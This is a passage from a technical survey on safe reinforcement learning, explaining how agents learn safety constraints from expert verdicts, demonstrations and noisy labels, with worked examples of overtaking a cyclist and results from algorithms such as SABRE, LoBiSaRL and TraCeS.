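In a small test, Lindner and colleagues measured how much slower an agent learns if it never explores beyond what it knows to be feasible. The agent had ten options, with values equally spaced between 0 and 1. Each option's reward and cost both equalled its value, and the cost threshold for feasibility was 0.25. G-ACOL could ask about any undecided option. A more cautious agent asked only about options it was almost sure were feasible, choosing the one with the most reward, and needed far more answers than G-ACOL.

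This is partly because the cost is a weight times the option's value. Every answer has the same amount of noise, so answers about options with larger values give a more precise estimate of the weight. If the threshold is known, one answer about the option at 1 gives at least as much information about the weight as 16 answers about any feasible option.

The researchers designed this test so that the cautious agent could succeed. It got stuck in their other environments. For example, in the problem with many irrelevant options, once the agent has confirmed that an option with no reward is feasible, it can keep asking about that option forever and learn nothing about the two that matter.

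An agent that is allowed to fail while learning may also have less to learn. Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, prove that a learned constraint only has to allow the best safe action and exclude the dangerous actions that the controller would otherwise prefer to it. In a simulation of a simple hovering vehicle, their agent learned a constraint that missed 43% of the safe combinations of state and action, but its actions differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the available range on average. The vehicle failed four times in 20 episodes of learning.

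### SABRE: asking about an action without taking it

SABRE, the algorithm by Bennett and colleagues, never takes an unsafe action if its assumptions hold. The agent starts with one policy known to be safe and a set of candidate safety functions, each of which labels every state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Between episodes, the expert labels single actions in states the agent has visited, including actions the agent didn't take. For example, a cleaning robot can turn around at the top of a staircase and later ask the expert whether rolling forward would have been safe.

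The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps the candidates that agree with every label so far. This set is called the version space.
2. It finds the region of disagreement, the states in which the remaining candidates disagree about at least one action.
3. It lists the policies that are safe under all the remaining candidates. The known safe policy is always on the list.
4. It ignores the task and learns a policy from this list that visits the region of disagreement as often as possible. It runs this policy for a batch of episodes, and the expert labels the disputed actions in the states it visited.
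5. After several such batches, it updates the list of safe policies, which may now let it reach new states, and explores again.
6. Finally, it learns the task itself, using only policies on the list.

The agent updates the list as many times as there are steps in an episode. Each update is meant to settle one more step, so that after h updates the agent almost always knows which actions are safe in the first h steps of any safe policy.

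A simpler agent would pursue the task from the start, and would switch to the known safe policy and ask for a label whenever it reached a disputed state. Bennett and colleagues reject this method because the agent would do nothing deliberate to resolve the disagreements, so it's hard to bound how long they would last or how many labels the agent would need to resolve them. The difficulty appears in their own test, where a high-reward path revealed little about safety and a low-reward path revealed more, so the agent did best to take the low-reward path first.

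In that test, which had five-step episodes and four actions, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 episodes and ended with a nearly optimal policy. The expert labelled about 0.2% of the state-action pairs the agent encountered, or at most about 280 labels. A standard algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar reward after many unsafe actions.

SABRE's safety guarantee holds with certainty, and it finds a nearly optimal safe policy with high probability. The number of labels it needs grows only logarithmically with the required precision, so making the result ten times as precise adds a roughly fixed number of labels. It also takes at least ten times as many episodes.

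These guarantees hold only if the agent has a known safe policy, the labels are error-free, and the set of candidates includes the true safety function. Suppose the safe gap for overtaking depends on speed, but all the candidates depend only on distance. Every candidate could then classify a fast, close pass as safe, and the agent would make it without asking the expert. Bennett and colleagues call it a major limitation that the guarantees depend on the assumptions about the candidates and the safe policy.

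### Finding the boundary from the safe side

In the first section's example with a boundary near x = 5, the agent could extrapolate from scores but not from yes-or-no labels. This matters even more if the agent has always stayed safe, because it might have feedback only for x = 1, 2 and 3. With scores, it could still try x = 4 with some confidence, but three yes labels are consistent with any boundary above 3. SABRE therefore has to query the expert about actions the agent hasn't taken.

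Errors in the verdicts can help the agent learn safely if they follow a known link function. The cyclist expert from earlier sections approves 99.3% of gaps of 2.5 m and 92% of gaps of 2 m, so the log-odds of a yes are 5 and 2.5. A straight line through these values reaches zero at 1.5 m, the true boundary. An agent that knows the link could therefore locate the boundary without passing closer than 2 m. However, it would need many answers, because it has to accurately measure approval rates that are close to 100%.

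### How one wrong label removes the true rule

Suppose the agent starts with the eight candidate rules from the single-threshold search, with minimum gaps of 1.1 m to 1.8 m, and the true minimum is 1.5 m. If the expert mistakenly approves a gap of 1.45 m, the agent discards every rule from 1.5 m upwards, including the true one. The remaining rules all allow 1.45 m, so the agent treats that gap as safe and never asks about it again. A mistaken no at 1.55 m would also remove the true rule, but would only make the agent too cautious.

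The agent may never detect the mistake. It asks only about cases on which the remaining candidate rules disagree, so at least one of them will fit the next answer. The labels in a batch, however, can together contradict every candidate. SABRE's definition then counts every policy as safe, because no candidate is left to rule any out. A practical version should fall back on the known safe policy instead.

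Even a small error rate is likely to produce at least one wrong label. With 280 labels and an error rate of 1%, the chance is 94%.

One remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. With a flip rate of 10% and independent mistakes, 13 repetitions make it at least 95% likely that all 280 majorities are correct, but this takes 3,640 answers. As we saw earlier, repetition requires far more answers if errors are more common near the boundary, where the disputed cases tend to be.

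The other remedy is to discard a rule only after substantial evidence against it. With a flip rate of 10%, each extra disagreement with the expert makes a rule nine times less likely. An agent that drops a rule once it is 1,000 times less likely than the best one will therefore drop it when it has four more disagreements than the best rule. The surviving rules form a confidence set, which contains the true rule with high probability. The agent can apply SABRE's test for safe policies to this set, but this no longer guarantees safety.

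### When safe actions teach nothing

Sridharan and Yoo use a confidence set of this kind to learn from noisy answers. In each round, their agent sees the current situation, chooses an action, and then learns how good every action would have been. It also receives a noisy signal, which can be a yes or no, about the constraint. Every action it chooses must be safe with high probability, so the agent must start with some actions it knows are safe.

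The agent looks for a good action among those that might be safe and converts it into one that is almost certainly safe, which usually sacrifices some reward. Sridharan and Yoo compare this sacrifice with what the agent can learn from the safer action, measured by how much the remaining candidate constraints disagree about its cost. If the candidates disagree a lot, the expert's answer will narrow the set, so the agent can't go on making such sacrifices forever. If they agree, the agent gives up reward and learns nothing, and may have to do the same in every later round.

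A linear constraint is a simple example of the second case. When the cost is a weighted sum and the only action known to be safe is doing nothing, that action has zero cost whatever the weights are. Feedback on it therefore can't show that any other action is safe, so the agent has to keep doing nothing. SABRE can start from such a policy because the expert also judges actions the agent hasn't taken.

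Sridharan and Yoo prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem when feedback is numerical with normal noise. If the uncompensated sacrifices don't fade on average, there is a set of safe actions whose costs the agent can learn exactly without being able to show that any other action is safe. The best safe action is outside this set and better than any action in it by a fixed amount, so an agent that must always be safe loses at least that amount in every round.

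The agent can do well with a linear constraint if it starts with a region of safe actions around zero. It then picks an action that might be safe and scales it down until it is safe under every remaining candidate constraint. Suppose a car's cost is a weight times its speed, with a threshold of 10, and the weight is between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent would like to drive at 20 m/s, which is safe only if the weight is at most 0.5. It slows to 12.5 m/s, which is safe for any weight in the range. At that speed, the candidates predict costs from 5 to 10, so the expert's answer is informative. In general, if the agent has to scale an action down by 30%, the candidates' predicted costs for the scaled-down action must differ by at least 30% of the threshold.

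With this method, the agent's total loss over T rounds grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors, compared with T^(2/3) for the best earlier algorithm for this setting. This bound is also inversely proportional to the size of the region known to be safe at the start, so halving that region doubles the bound.

If violations only have to be small on average, the agent can try the promising action directly, and staying safe mostly stops conflicting with gathering information. Under a hard constraint, however, a car must not exceed the limit even while it is learning.

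### Leaving room for later steps

This last setting has no dynamics, whereas a car can take an acceptable action now that leaves it with no acceptable action later. Wachi and colleagues criticise SABRE's assumption that every state has a safe action. They point out that even a Formula One driver can't do anything safe at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. The agent can avoid this situation if the expert rejects the acceleration that leads to it, but the expert has to foresee the crash.

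Their algorithm, LoBiSaRL, aims to keep every remaining step of an episode safe with high probability. Its generalised linear model applies a known link function to a weighted sum of each step's features, which we can call the safety score. The agent needs a low estimate of the score that is very unlikely to be too high, and it has two ways of getting one:

- It can fit the weights to past verdicts and subtract a margin for uncertainty. This works poorly when there are few verdicts.
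- It can start from the score at the beginning of the episode and subtract the most that the score could have fallen since then. This works without many verdicts, but the estimate gets worse as the episode goes on.

The agent uses whichever estimate is higher. The second estimate also assumes that similar states and actions have similar features, and that the agent knows a conservative policy, such as driving slowly at a constant speed, that keeps the state from changing much in one step. The further the agent departs from this policy, the faster the state may change.

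Before acting, the agent also subtracts from its low estimate the most that the score could fall by the end of the episode. Suppose the low estimate is 6, the score has to stay above 3, and conservative driving could lower it by 0.1 in each of the 20 remaining steps. The agent must reserve 2 points for those steps, which leaves 1 point for driving faster. Early in an episode, more steps remain, so it has to reserve more and has less left for driving faster.

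If every step is safe with probability at least p, independently of the others, then k steps are all safe with probability at least pᵏ. (The theorem as printed uses 1 − p in place of p, apparently by mistake.) To guarantee a 95% chance of 50 safe steps, p must be about 0.999, so the expert's verdicts must be nearly unanimous. If an attentive expert wrongly rejects 1% of safe steps, the model's estimate of the chance of 50 safe steps can't exceed 61%, however carefully the agent drives.

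Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL in 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids. Each episode lasted 50 steps, and the agent moved in its intended direction 80% of the time. The table gives the average reward, relative to an agent that ignored safety, and the average number of unsafe actions.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignores safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
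| Linear model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checks only the current step | 0.86 | 3.3 |
| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

Looking ahead removed the remaining unsafe actions but reduced the reward by about a tenth. There were no violations in 100 grids, so the true share of grids with a violation is probably below 3%. However, the researchers generated the safety function from the same kind of model that LoBiSaRL assumes, so the test doesn't show what happens when the model is wrong.

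### A person who can stop the agent

An early alternative was to have a person block unsafe actions as they happen. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for four hours and block actions that would have led to a catastrophe, then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without harming the agent's learning. They estimated that harder environments would require an infeasible amount of human labour. The person also has to react in time, which in traffic is much harder than judging a recording afterwards.

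A person can instead stop runs in a simulator, so that the agent learns when to raise an alarm in the real world. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, collect the states in which a person stopped a robot and raise an alarm whenever the robot comes within a set distance of one. They choose this distance by conformal prediction, which assumes only that the next failure comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. With 25 recorded failures, the highest average detection rate the system can guarantee for future failures is about 96%. It may also raise many false alarms.

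This guarantee applies to the policy that produced the recorded failures. If the agent keeps learning, its new policy may fail in different ways, and the person has to watch new runs to recalibrate the alarm. The method therefore suits a finished policy better than one that is still changing.

### Staying safe with verdicts on whole trajectories

SABRE and LoBiSaRL need judgments of single steps, and Sridharan and Yoo's agent needs feedback on single actions, so their guarantees don't directly apply when the expert judges whole trajectories.

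Keeping only the candidates that fit the verdicts would still work. If the expert rejects a trajectory for even one unsafe step, an error-free yes shows that every step was safe. The difficulty is getting informative verdicts. If the agent runs only trajectories that every remaining candidate allows, it can already predict that an error-free expert will say yes, so the answers teach it nothing more about the constraint. To learn more, it has to either show the expert trajectories it hasn't run in the real world, such as simulated ones, or learn from how often noisy experts say yes.

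Chen and colleagues take the second route, and their guarantee does cover verdicts on whole trajectories. As described earlier, their agent starts from a safe policy and estimates its margin from the share of people who accept each trajectory. To stay safe, it maximises

reward + η × ln(margin)

where η is a small constant, and each additional constraint adds another logarithm. As the margin shrinks, the logarithm pushes the policy away from the boundary with a strength of η/margin, so the push is ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5. The agent uses a cautiously low estimate of the margin, which makes the push stronger still, and limits each change to the policy so that no margin can fall by more than half. The slightly altered policies that it runs to find out which changes would help stay feasible too.

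In their simulated test with six states, the agent never ran a policy that broke a constraint. Liu, Kline and Wei's method, which adjusts a penalty weight, broke a constraint in about two thirds of its iterations but ended closer to the best possible reward. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they adjusted eight parameters of a language model using simulated human judgements. Their method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74 with no infeasible policies. The penalty method reached 2.94, but 43.5% of its policies were infeasible.

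This guarantee limits only the average over trajectories, so an agent could meet it throughout training and still produce trajectories the expert would reject.

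## What happens when the expert is wrong, inconsistent or biased?

Most tests so far have replaced the expert with a script that never makes mistakes. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy, especially when it comes from people. An expert can make a false alarm (a no to an acceptable trajectory) or a miss (a yes to an unacceptable one). Whether more verdicts help depends on the pattern of these errors.

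| Kind of error | Example, if the true minimum gap is 1.5 m | Do more verdicts cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | The expert presses the wrong button on one clip in ten | Yes, if the agent only needs to know which answer is more likely |
| Unequal error rates | The expert rejects 20% of acceptable overtakes but never accepts a bad one | Only if the agent can estimate both rates |
| Consistent bias | The expert applies a 1.3 m rule | No, the agent just learns 1.3 m more precisely |
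| Drift | The expert accepts 1.3 m in the first week and insists on 1.7 m by the fourth | Only recent verdicts help |
| Disagreement | Some passengers accept 1.3 m and others want 1.7 m | No, they measure the disagreement but don't settle whose rule to use |

### How wrong verdicts change the labels of steps

RLSF marks a state as unsafe if less than half of its occurrences are in accepted segments. Suppose a safe state occurs in safe segments a fraction q of the time, and otherwise in segments that are unsafe because of something else. If the expert has a false-alarm rate f and a miss rate m, the share of the state's occurrences in accepted segments approaches

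q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m

The first term comes from safe segments that the expert correctly accepts, and the second from unsafe segments that the expert wrongly accepts.

When f and m both equal e, this share differs from one half by (1 − 2e)(q − ½). If e is below one half, the difference has the same sign as it would with a perfect expert, so given enough verdicts, RLSF classifies every state as it would without the errors. But the difference is smaller, so the agent needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many verdicts to detect it, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

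Unequal rates can change the classification. With q = 0.6, f = 0.2 and m = 0, the share is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so RLSF marks the safe state as unsafe. More verdicts make the agent more confident in this mistake. An expert who says no whenever in doubt would produce this pattern and add to RLSF's tendency to be too cautious.

An unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment, so its q is zero and its share is m, the expert's miss rate on segments that contain that state. RLSF learns that the state is safe if m is above one half. Chirra and colleagues' safety guarantee assumes that the expert never misses a violation, so RLSF can tolerate more error than the guarantee allows, at least with unlimited data. But an expert who catches 95% of all violations could still miss nearly every close pass in the car's blind spot, and RLSF would then learn that those passes are safe.

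Equal error rates are harmless only when the cut-off is one half. *Cost Sensitive Learning in the Presence of Symmetric Label Noise* (2019) shows that they can change the best classification when misses and false alarms are weighted differently, which is the usual reason for choosing another cut-off. With f and m at 20%, even the safest state's share can't exceed 0.8. If a cautious designer required a share of 0.85, RLSF would therefore mark every state as unsafe.

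### TraCeS with flipped labels

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS by flipping labels at random, both in pretraining and while the policy was learning. Each run used 1,000 labelled trajectories and a hidden cost limit of 25. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost, with the cost's standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Task | No flips | 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
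|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,522, 16.3 (4.7) | 2,607, 15.9 (7.8) | 2,293, 24.4 (14.1) | 2,346, 17.2 (18.9) |
| Hopper | 1,426, 18.0 (4.7) | 1,344, 33.9 (20.6) | 1,373, 27.3 (29.2) | 1,310, 49.0 (55.2) |
| AntRun | 494, 23.0 (4.0) | 469, 21.0 (4.0) | 364, 18.8 (8.4) | 310, 25.8 (15.0) |
| CarRun | 566, 21.4 (4.8) | 544, 17.8 (3.1) | 532, 11.7 (6.7) | 457, 27.4 (35.7) |

In Ant and CarRun, the cost stayed near or below the limit with up to 10% noise, and the reward declined only slightly. Low and colleagues conclude that this holds for all tasks, but Hopper's cost exceeded the limit by 36% with only 5% noise, and AntRun lost 26% of its reward with 10% noise. For 20% noise, they describe a modest increase in cost in some tasks, but Hopper's cost was almost twice the limit, and only Ant's stayed below it.

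If each Hopper average comes from eight runs, as in the main experiments, the standard errors are about 7, 10 and 20 at the three noise levels, so the dip at 10% noise is probably due to chance. It is clearer that results vary more between runs as noise increases. At 20% noise, the standard deviation of the cost was roughly four to twelve times as large as without noise, depending on the task. Someone who trains a single policy on noisy labels could therefore get one whose cost is far over the limit, even in a task where the average looks acceptable.

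Low and colleagues argue that noise makes TraCeS more conservative. Noisy labels make the predicted probabilities more variable, which widens the gap in Jensen's inequality, so the agent works to a stricter limit than necessary. This could explain why both reward and cost fell on CarRun at 10% noise. The argument can't account for costs above the limit, however, because both sides of the inequality use the network's own predictions, and the true cost can still exceed the limit if those predictions are wrong.

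With the 90% target, noisy labels should also have made the agent cautious, so that it gave up a lot of reward to reduce its cost. If 20% of labels are wrong, a network that fits them perfectly predicts only an 80% chance of a yes, even for a flawless trajectory. The learned cost of that trajectory is then −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, more than twice the limit of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, so no policy can satisfy the constraint. The reward did fall in all four tasks, but the average true cost was higher than without noise, which suggests that the network often assigned costs to the wrong steps.

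The test covers only random errors, since it flipped the labels of partial trajectories at random. A 1,000-step run has 50 of these labels, so at 10% noise about 45 correct labels remain to outweigh the five wrong ones. A person who overlooks a violation at step 300 would probably keep answering yes at every later checkpoint, so those errors wouldn't cancel out.

*COLLIE* (2026), which uses human labels to guide which skills an agent learns, tested a different pattern of labelling errors. It assigned random labels only to states in a band around the safety boundary, where people are most likely to be unsure, and the method remained robust. If the band is narrow, these errors matter less for safety because the states the agent confuses are only slightly safe or slightly unsafe.

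Results worsened more steadily in a test that used comparisons instead of yes-or-no verdicts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* measures the distance between the learned and true distributions of costs in a robot navigation task. This distance rose from 16.8 with clean labels to 24.5 with 5% noise, 36.8 with 10% and 82.8 with 30%. For a standard comparison model, the distance was much larger with clean labels (42.7) but slightly smaller with 30% noise (79.6). A method's advantage on clean labels may therefore disappear when the expert is unreliable.

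### A small test with a person

Low and colleagues also trained TraCeS on labels from a person. The simulated HalfCheetah robot had to stay upright for 150 steps, and the person rejected a trajectory if they saw the robot fall. Each method had three training runs, each with 100 labelled trajectories. The person then judged ten test runs from each trained policy, without knowing which method had produced them.

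| Method | Test runs without a fall | Standard deviation between training runs |
|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% (20 of 30) | 17.0 |
| RLSF | 50.0% (15 of 30) | 8.2 |
| Simple baseline | 33.3% (10 of 30) | 26.2 |

TraCeS and RLSF differed by five test runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. Even with TraCeS, the robot fell in a third of its runs. A fall is easy to see, so the person probably made few errors, though Low and colleagues don't report how many.

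The researchers disabled the task reward so that the robot learned only from the person's feedback. This makes the methods easier to compare, but it removes the main danger of a wrong verdict, because the robot could earn no task reward from behaviour that the learned constraint wrongly accepted.

### How the reward leads the agent to the errors

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 manoeuvres, and the 500 unsafe ones are all faster than the safe ones. A constraint model that classifies 99% of manoeuvres correctly will still accept about five unsafe ones. If the agent picks the fastest manoeuvre that the model accepts, it will always pick one of those five.

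False alarms have a milder effect. If the model wrongly rejects five safe manoeuvres, the agent picks another safe one that is nearly as fast. Average accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how safe the policy will be.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) describes the same problem in mathematical optimisation, where solutions found with a learned constraint often violate the true one. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025) identifies underestimation of future cost as a key cause of constraint violations during training, even when a safe optimal policy exists.

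Raising the penalty weight doesn't help if the learned model predicts zero cost for an unsafe action. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with two actions and a cost limit of zero. The safe action has no reward and no cost, while the unsafe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The model predicts zero cost for both. The algorithm raises the penalty weight without limit in response to the real violations, but the weight multiplies a predicted cost of zero, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action. RLSF and TraCeS adjust the weight using the estimated cost, so they wouldn't raise it in this example.

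The agent can recover from a mistaken approval if the expert sees the unsafe behaviour again and rejects it. If the expert misses 20% of violations at random, they will reject the same behaviour about eight times in ten more verdicts. But the agent has to ask again, which RLSF's novelty rule discourages. Asking again doesn't help when the misses are consistent. An expert who can't see the blind spot will approve a close pass there every time, and each approval makes the agent more confident that the pass is safe.

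Some errors make the agent too cautious rather than too risky. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) tested a motion planner with several faulty signals. Errors in the estimated distance to the constraint boundary made the planner too cautious, including when it used a network trained on only half of the workspace. But when the distances were exact and the planner's model of its own speed was 80% off, it violated each constraint several times. An agent therefore needs to predict where its actions lead as well as have a good constraint model.

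### Asking again

The simplest remedy is to ask for several verdicts on the same trajectory. *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) found that relabelling selected examples is worthwhile when labelling is imperfect, and that the benefits are substantial for some combinations of label quality and cost.

The alternative to repeating a question is to ask the expert about a new trajectory. With an error rate of 20%, the majority of three independent verdicts is wrong 10.4% of the time. By the formula for RLSF's step labels, classifying a state from these majority verdicts takes about 1.6 times as many labelled segments as with a perfect expert, and therefore 4.8 times as many answers. With one verdict per segment, it takes only 2.8 times as many answers. By this calculation, labelling new segments is a better use of the expert's time, provided that they are just as informative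 and take no extra resources to produce.

*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) similarly concludes that, in image labelling and other crowd work, it is better to label many examples once than a few examples several times if examples are easy to obtain and the workers are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) uses an algorithm to choose between labelling new examples and relabelling old ones. On a robot navigation data set with simulated annotators, this mixture was at least as accurate as labelling only new examples, and its advantage grew as the annotators got noisier. Repeated labels are most useful when a single wrong label does lasting damage, as in SABRE, or when new trajectories are hard to obtain.

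*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) argues that asking the same expert again can replace asking several people, assuming that errors are rare and independent. This helps when only one expert is available, but people may remember a clip and repeat their answer. Asking again also doesn't correct a consistent bias. If a 1.4 m gap is unsafe but the expert accepts anything above 1.3 m, they will approve it every time, and taking the majority of their answers won't correct the error.

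Asking the expert about the same trajectory weeks apart can reveal drift. Suppose the expert's minimum gap rises from 1.3 m to 1.7 m halfway through training. Pooling the verdicts would then give 50% approval for a 1.5 m gap, the same as for an expert who had been undecided all along. TraCeS retrains on both old and new verdicts, so the old rule would still influence it. Discarding old verdicts would help it adapt but could make the policy overly cautious, as it did with RLSF.

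Low and colleagues assume that the expert is reasonably consistent, and say that drifting feedback may require extra calibration. They cite their test with a cost limit of 50 as evidence about changing standards, but that limit stayed the same throughout each run, so the agent never had to adapt to a change.

### Weighing several experts

If several experts judge the same trajectories, the agent can estimate how reliable each one is without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed this idea for errors in patient records. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, extended it to train a classifier at the same time, with a separate false-alarm rate and miss rate for each expert. In terms of trajectories, their method works as follows:

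1. The agent starts with the share of experts who accepted each trajectory as the probability that it is acceptable.
2. It estimates each expert's two error rates by comparing their verdicts with these probabilities, and fits the classifier to the same probabilities.
3. It recalculates the probabilities from the classifier's predictions and the verdicts, giving more weight to reliable experts.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

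An expert whose two error rates both equal e has a weight proportional to ln((1 − e)/e), which is 2.2 for an error rate of 10% and 0.41 for 40%. If one expert with a 10% error rate says no and five with a 40% error rate say yes, the total evidence slightly favours no, whereas a majority vote would give yes.

This calculation assumes that experts make their errors independently. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not generally true, since almost all radiologists agree on an advanced cancer. They also assume that an expert is equally reliable on all cases of the same class, although some radiologists are better at detecting certain kinds of lesions. Errors that all the experts share are the more serious problem for safety. If no passenger can see the blind spot, they will all approve the close pass, and the method will take their agreement as evidence that they are reliable.

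Experts may also disagree because they want different things. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies people who compare trajectories with different goals but share a rule about what is unsafe. Lin and Brown prove that if everyone cares enough about safety, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one. In their experiments, this held even when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

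The same model can misrepresent everything except the shared safety rule, which it preserves only because all the groups agree on it. Lin and Brown prove that if one group's share of the data exceeds a certain threshold, always at least one half, the model's ranking exactly matches that group's. If 80% of the verdicts come from passengers who accept a 1.3 m gap and 20% from cyclists who want 1.7 m, then 80% of the verdicts on a 1.5 m gap will be yes. Collecting more verdicts will make the estimate of that figure more precise, but someone still has to decide how much the cyclists' answers should count.

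### Correcting for known error rates

If we know the two error rates, we can undo their average effect. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), show that when the rates are unequal, the best classifier for the noisy labels differs from the best one for the true labels only in its cut-off. The corrected cut-off is

(1 − f + m)/2

With f = 0.2 and m = 0, the cut-off is 0.40. The safe state with a share of 0.48 is now above it, so the agent marks that state as safe again. The correction removes the effect of the expert's errors, but RLSF still tends to overestimate costs.

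Their other method changes the training loss. Let L_yes be the loss the classifier would get if the true answer were yes, and L_no the loss if it were no. The corrected losses are:

after a yes:  [(1 − m) L_yes − f L_no] / (1 − f − m)

after a no:  [(1 − f) L_no − m L_yes] / (1 − f − m)

In the same example, a yes contributes 1.25 L_yes − 0.25 L_no to the loss and a no contributes L_no. A truly acceptable trajectory gets a yes 80% of the time, so its average loss is 0.8 × (1.25 L_yes − 0.25 L_no) + 0.2 × L_no = L_yes, the same as if the expert had made no errors. The denominator shrinks as the error rates rise, so each verdict has a larger effect and the agent needs more verdicts. On a synthetic data set with 40% of the labels corrupted, the two methods were over 88% accurate.

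The agent needs a way to estimate the expert's error rates. Natarajan and colleagues choose them by cross-validation, trying different values and checking the results on held-out data. Catch trials can also provide an estimate, but only for obvious cases. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes a loss that doesn't need the rates.

A wrong estimate can make the agent less safe. Lowering the cut-off to 0.40 lets an unsafe state pass if the expert misses it more than 40% of the time, rather than more than 50%. These corrections also assume, as *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) states explicitly, that the chance of an error depends only on the true answer, not on the example. This assumption fails where the expert has a blind spot, because the expert misses a far larger share of unsafe states there than elsewhere.

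### Leaving a safety margin

A safety margin makes the agent meet a stricter limit than the one it has learned, so that small errors don't cause violations. TraCeS could add a margin by raising the target share of acceptable trajectories. Low and colleagues tried a target of 99% instead of 90% on four tasks with clean labels. The average cost fell from 23.0 to 19.6 in AntRun and from 21.4 to 20.0 in CarRun, stayed at 18.0 in Hopper, and rose from 16.3 to 20.4 in Ant. The stricter target didn't reliably create a margin, perhaps because errors in the learned costs mattered more than the target.

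Conformal methods offer another way to set the margin. They compare the learned constraint with the truth on held-out examples and choose a margin large enough to cover most of the errors. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), one such method consistently kept violations below the specified rate. But when the errors were large or the tolerance was very low, it could fall back on the standard treatment, which may be far too conservative.

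Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, combine a margin with a final test. They split a set of prompts into two parts. On the first part, they train a language model to be helpful while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below the limit. On the second part, they calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost and return the model only if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

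Suppose the average cost is 0.10 below the limit and individual costs have a standard deviation of 1. With 400 test prompts, the 95% upper bound is about 0.02 below the limit and the model passes, but with 200 the bound is about 0.02 above the limit and the model fails. The test requires a lower average cost when there are fewer prompts, which is what we want for a safety constraint.

However, the test uses a model learned from people's judgements, so it limits the predicted harm and not the actual harm. If those people consistently overlooked a danger, the model will predict little harm from it and the test will pass. A conformal margin has the same weakness if the same experts labelled the held-out examples. To detect the danger they missed, the agent needs another source of information, such as a sensor that measures the gap to the cyclist.

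## How do verdicts compare with demonstrations, comparisons and written feedback?

People can also teach a constraint by doing the task themselves, by saying which of two trajectories was less safe, by stopping a run, or by writing down what was wrong with it. Some of these inputs give more information than a yes-or-no verdict, but they require more from the expert or depend on stronger assumptions.

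### Demonstrations when the agent knows the reward

If an expert who obeys the constraint demonstrates a task, the demonstration works like a yes verdict on the expert's trajectory. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) also uses demonstrations to identify trajectories that break the constraint. It assumes that the agent knows the reward and the dynamics, and that the expert earns nearly as much reward as the constraint allows. If the agent can find a trajectory with the same start and goal but a higher reward, that trajectory must break the constraint, since the expert did not take it.

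Suppose a car earns less reward the further it swings out to overtake a cyclist, and an expert leaves a gap of 1.5 m. Every otherwise identical pass with a smaller gap earns more reward, so all of them must be unsafe, or the expert would have chosen one. This single demonstration locates the threshold. The earlier search among eight candidate thresholds needed three verdicts to do the same, and far more when the expert made mistakes.

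Only if the expert is exactly optimal can we conclude that every faster route is unsafe. If the expert takes 105 seconds but may be up to 5% slower than the fastest safe route, only routes under 100 seconds are certainly unsafe.

The method by Chou and colleagues has three steps:

1. The agent randomly samples trajectories that have a higher reward than the demonstration and respect the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal.
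2. It divides the space of possible situations into cells.
3. It marks each cell safe or unsafe so that no demonstration enters an unsafe cell and every higher-reward trajectory enters at least one.

The last condition is the same as RLSF's rule that a no means at least one unsafe step. A demonstration thus supplies one yes and any number of inferred noes, but the agent still has to work out which steps were unsafe. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats the states on higher-reward trajectories as unlabelled, and marks as unsafe mainly those far from every demonstrated state. Someone has to choose the distance threshold, and if it is close to zero, nearly every state the expert didn't visit counts as unsafe.

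The agent also learns only about limits that keep the expert from earning more reward. If a driver has no reason to cross a field, their route doesn't show whether the field is safe.

Inferring a constraint from demonstrations depends on knowing the driver's reward. Suppose the driver passes at 2 m because a wide, smooth curve is more comfortable. An agent whose reward counts only travel time will infer that 1.9 m is unsafe, mistaking a preference for a rule. The agent can also miss a rule. If the driver would enjoy speeding but obeys the speed limit, and the agent's reward omits that enjoyment, the agent has no reason to infer that a limit exists. A verdict avoids both mistakes because the expert directly judges whether the trajectory is acceptable.

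### Demonstrations when the reward is unknown

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) no longer requires the reward to be known. It assumes that several demonstrators obey the same constraints but have different goals, such as turning left or turning right. Each cost is a weighted sum of known features, and the constraints limit average costs.

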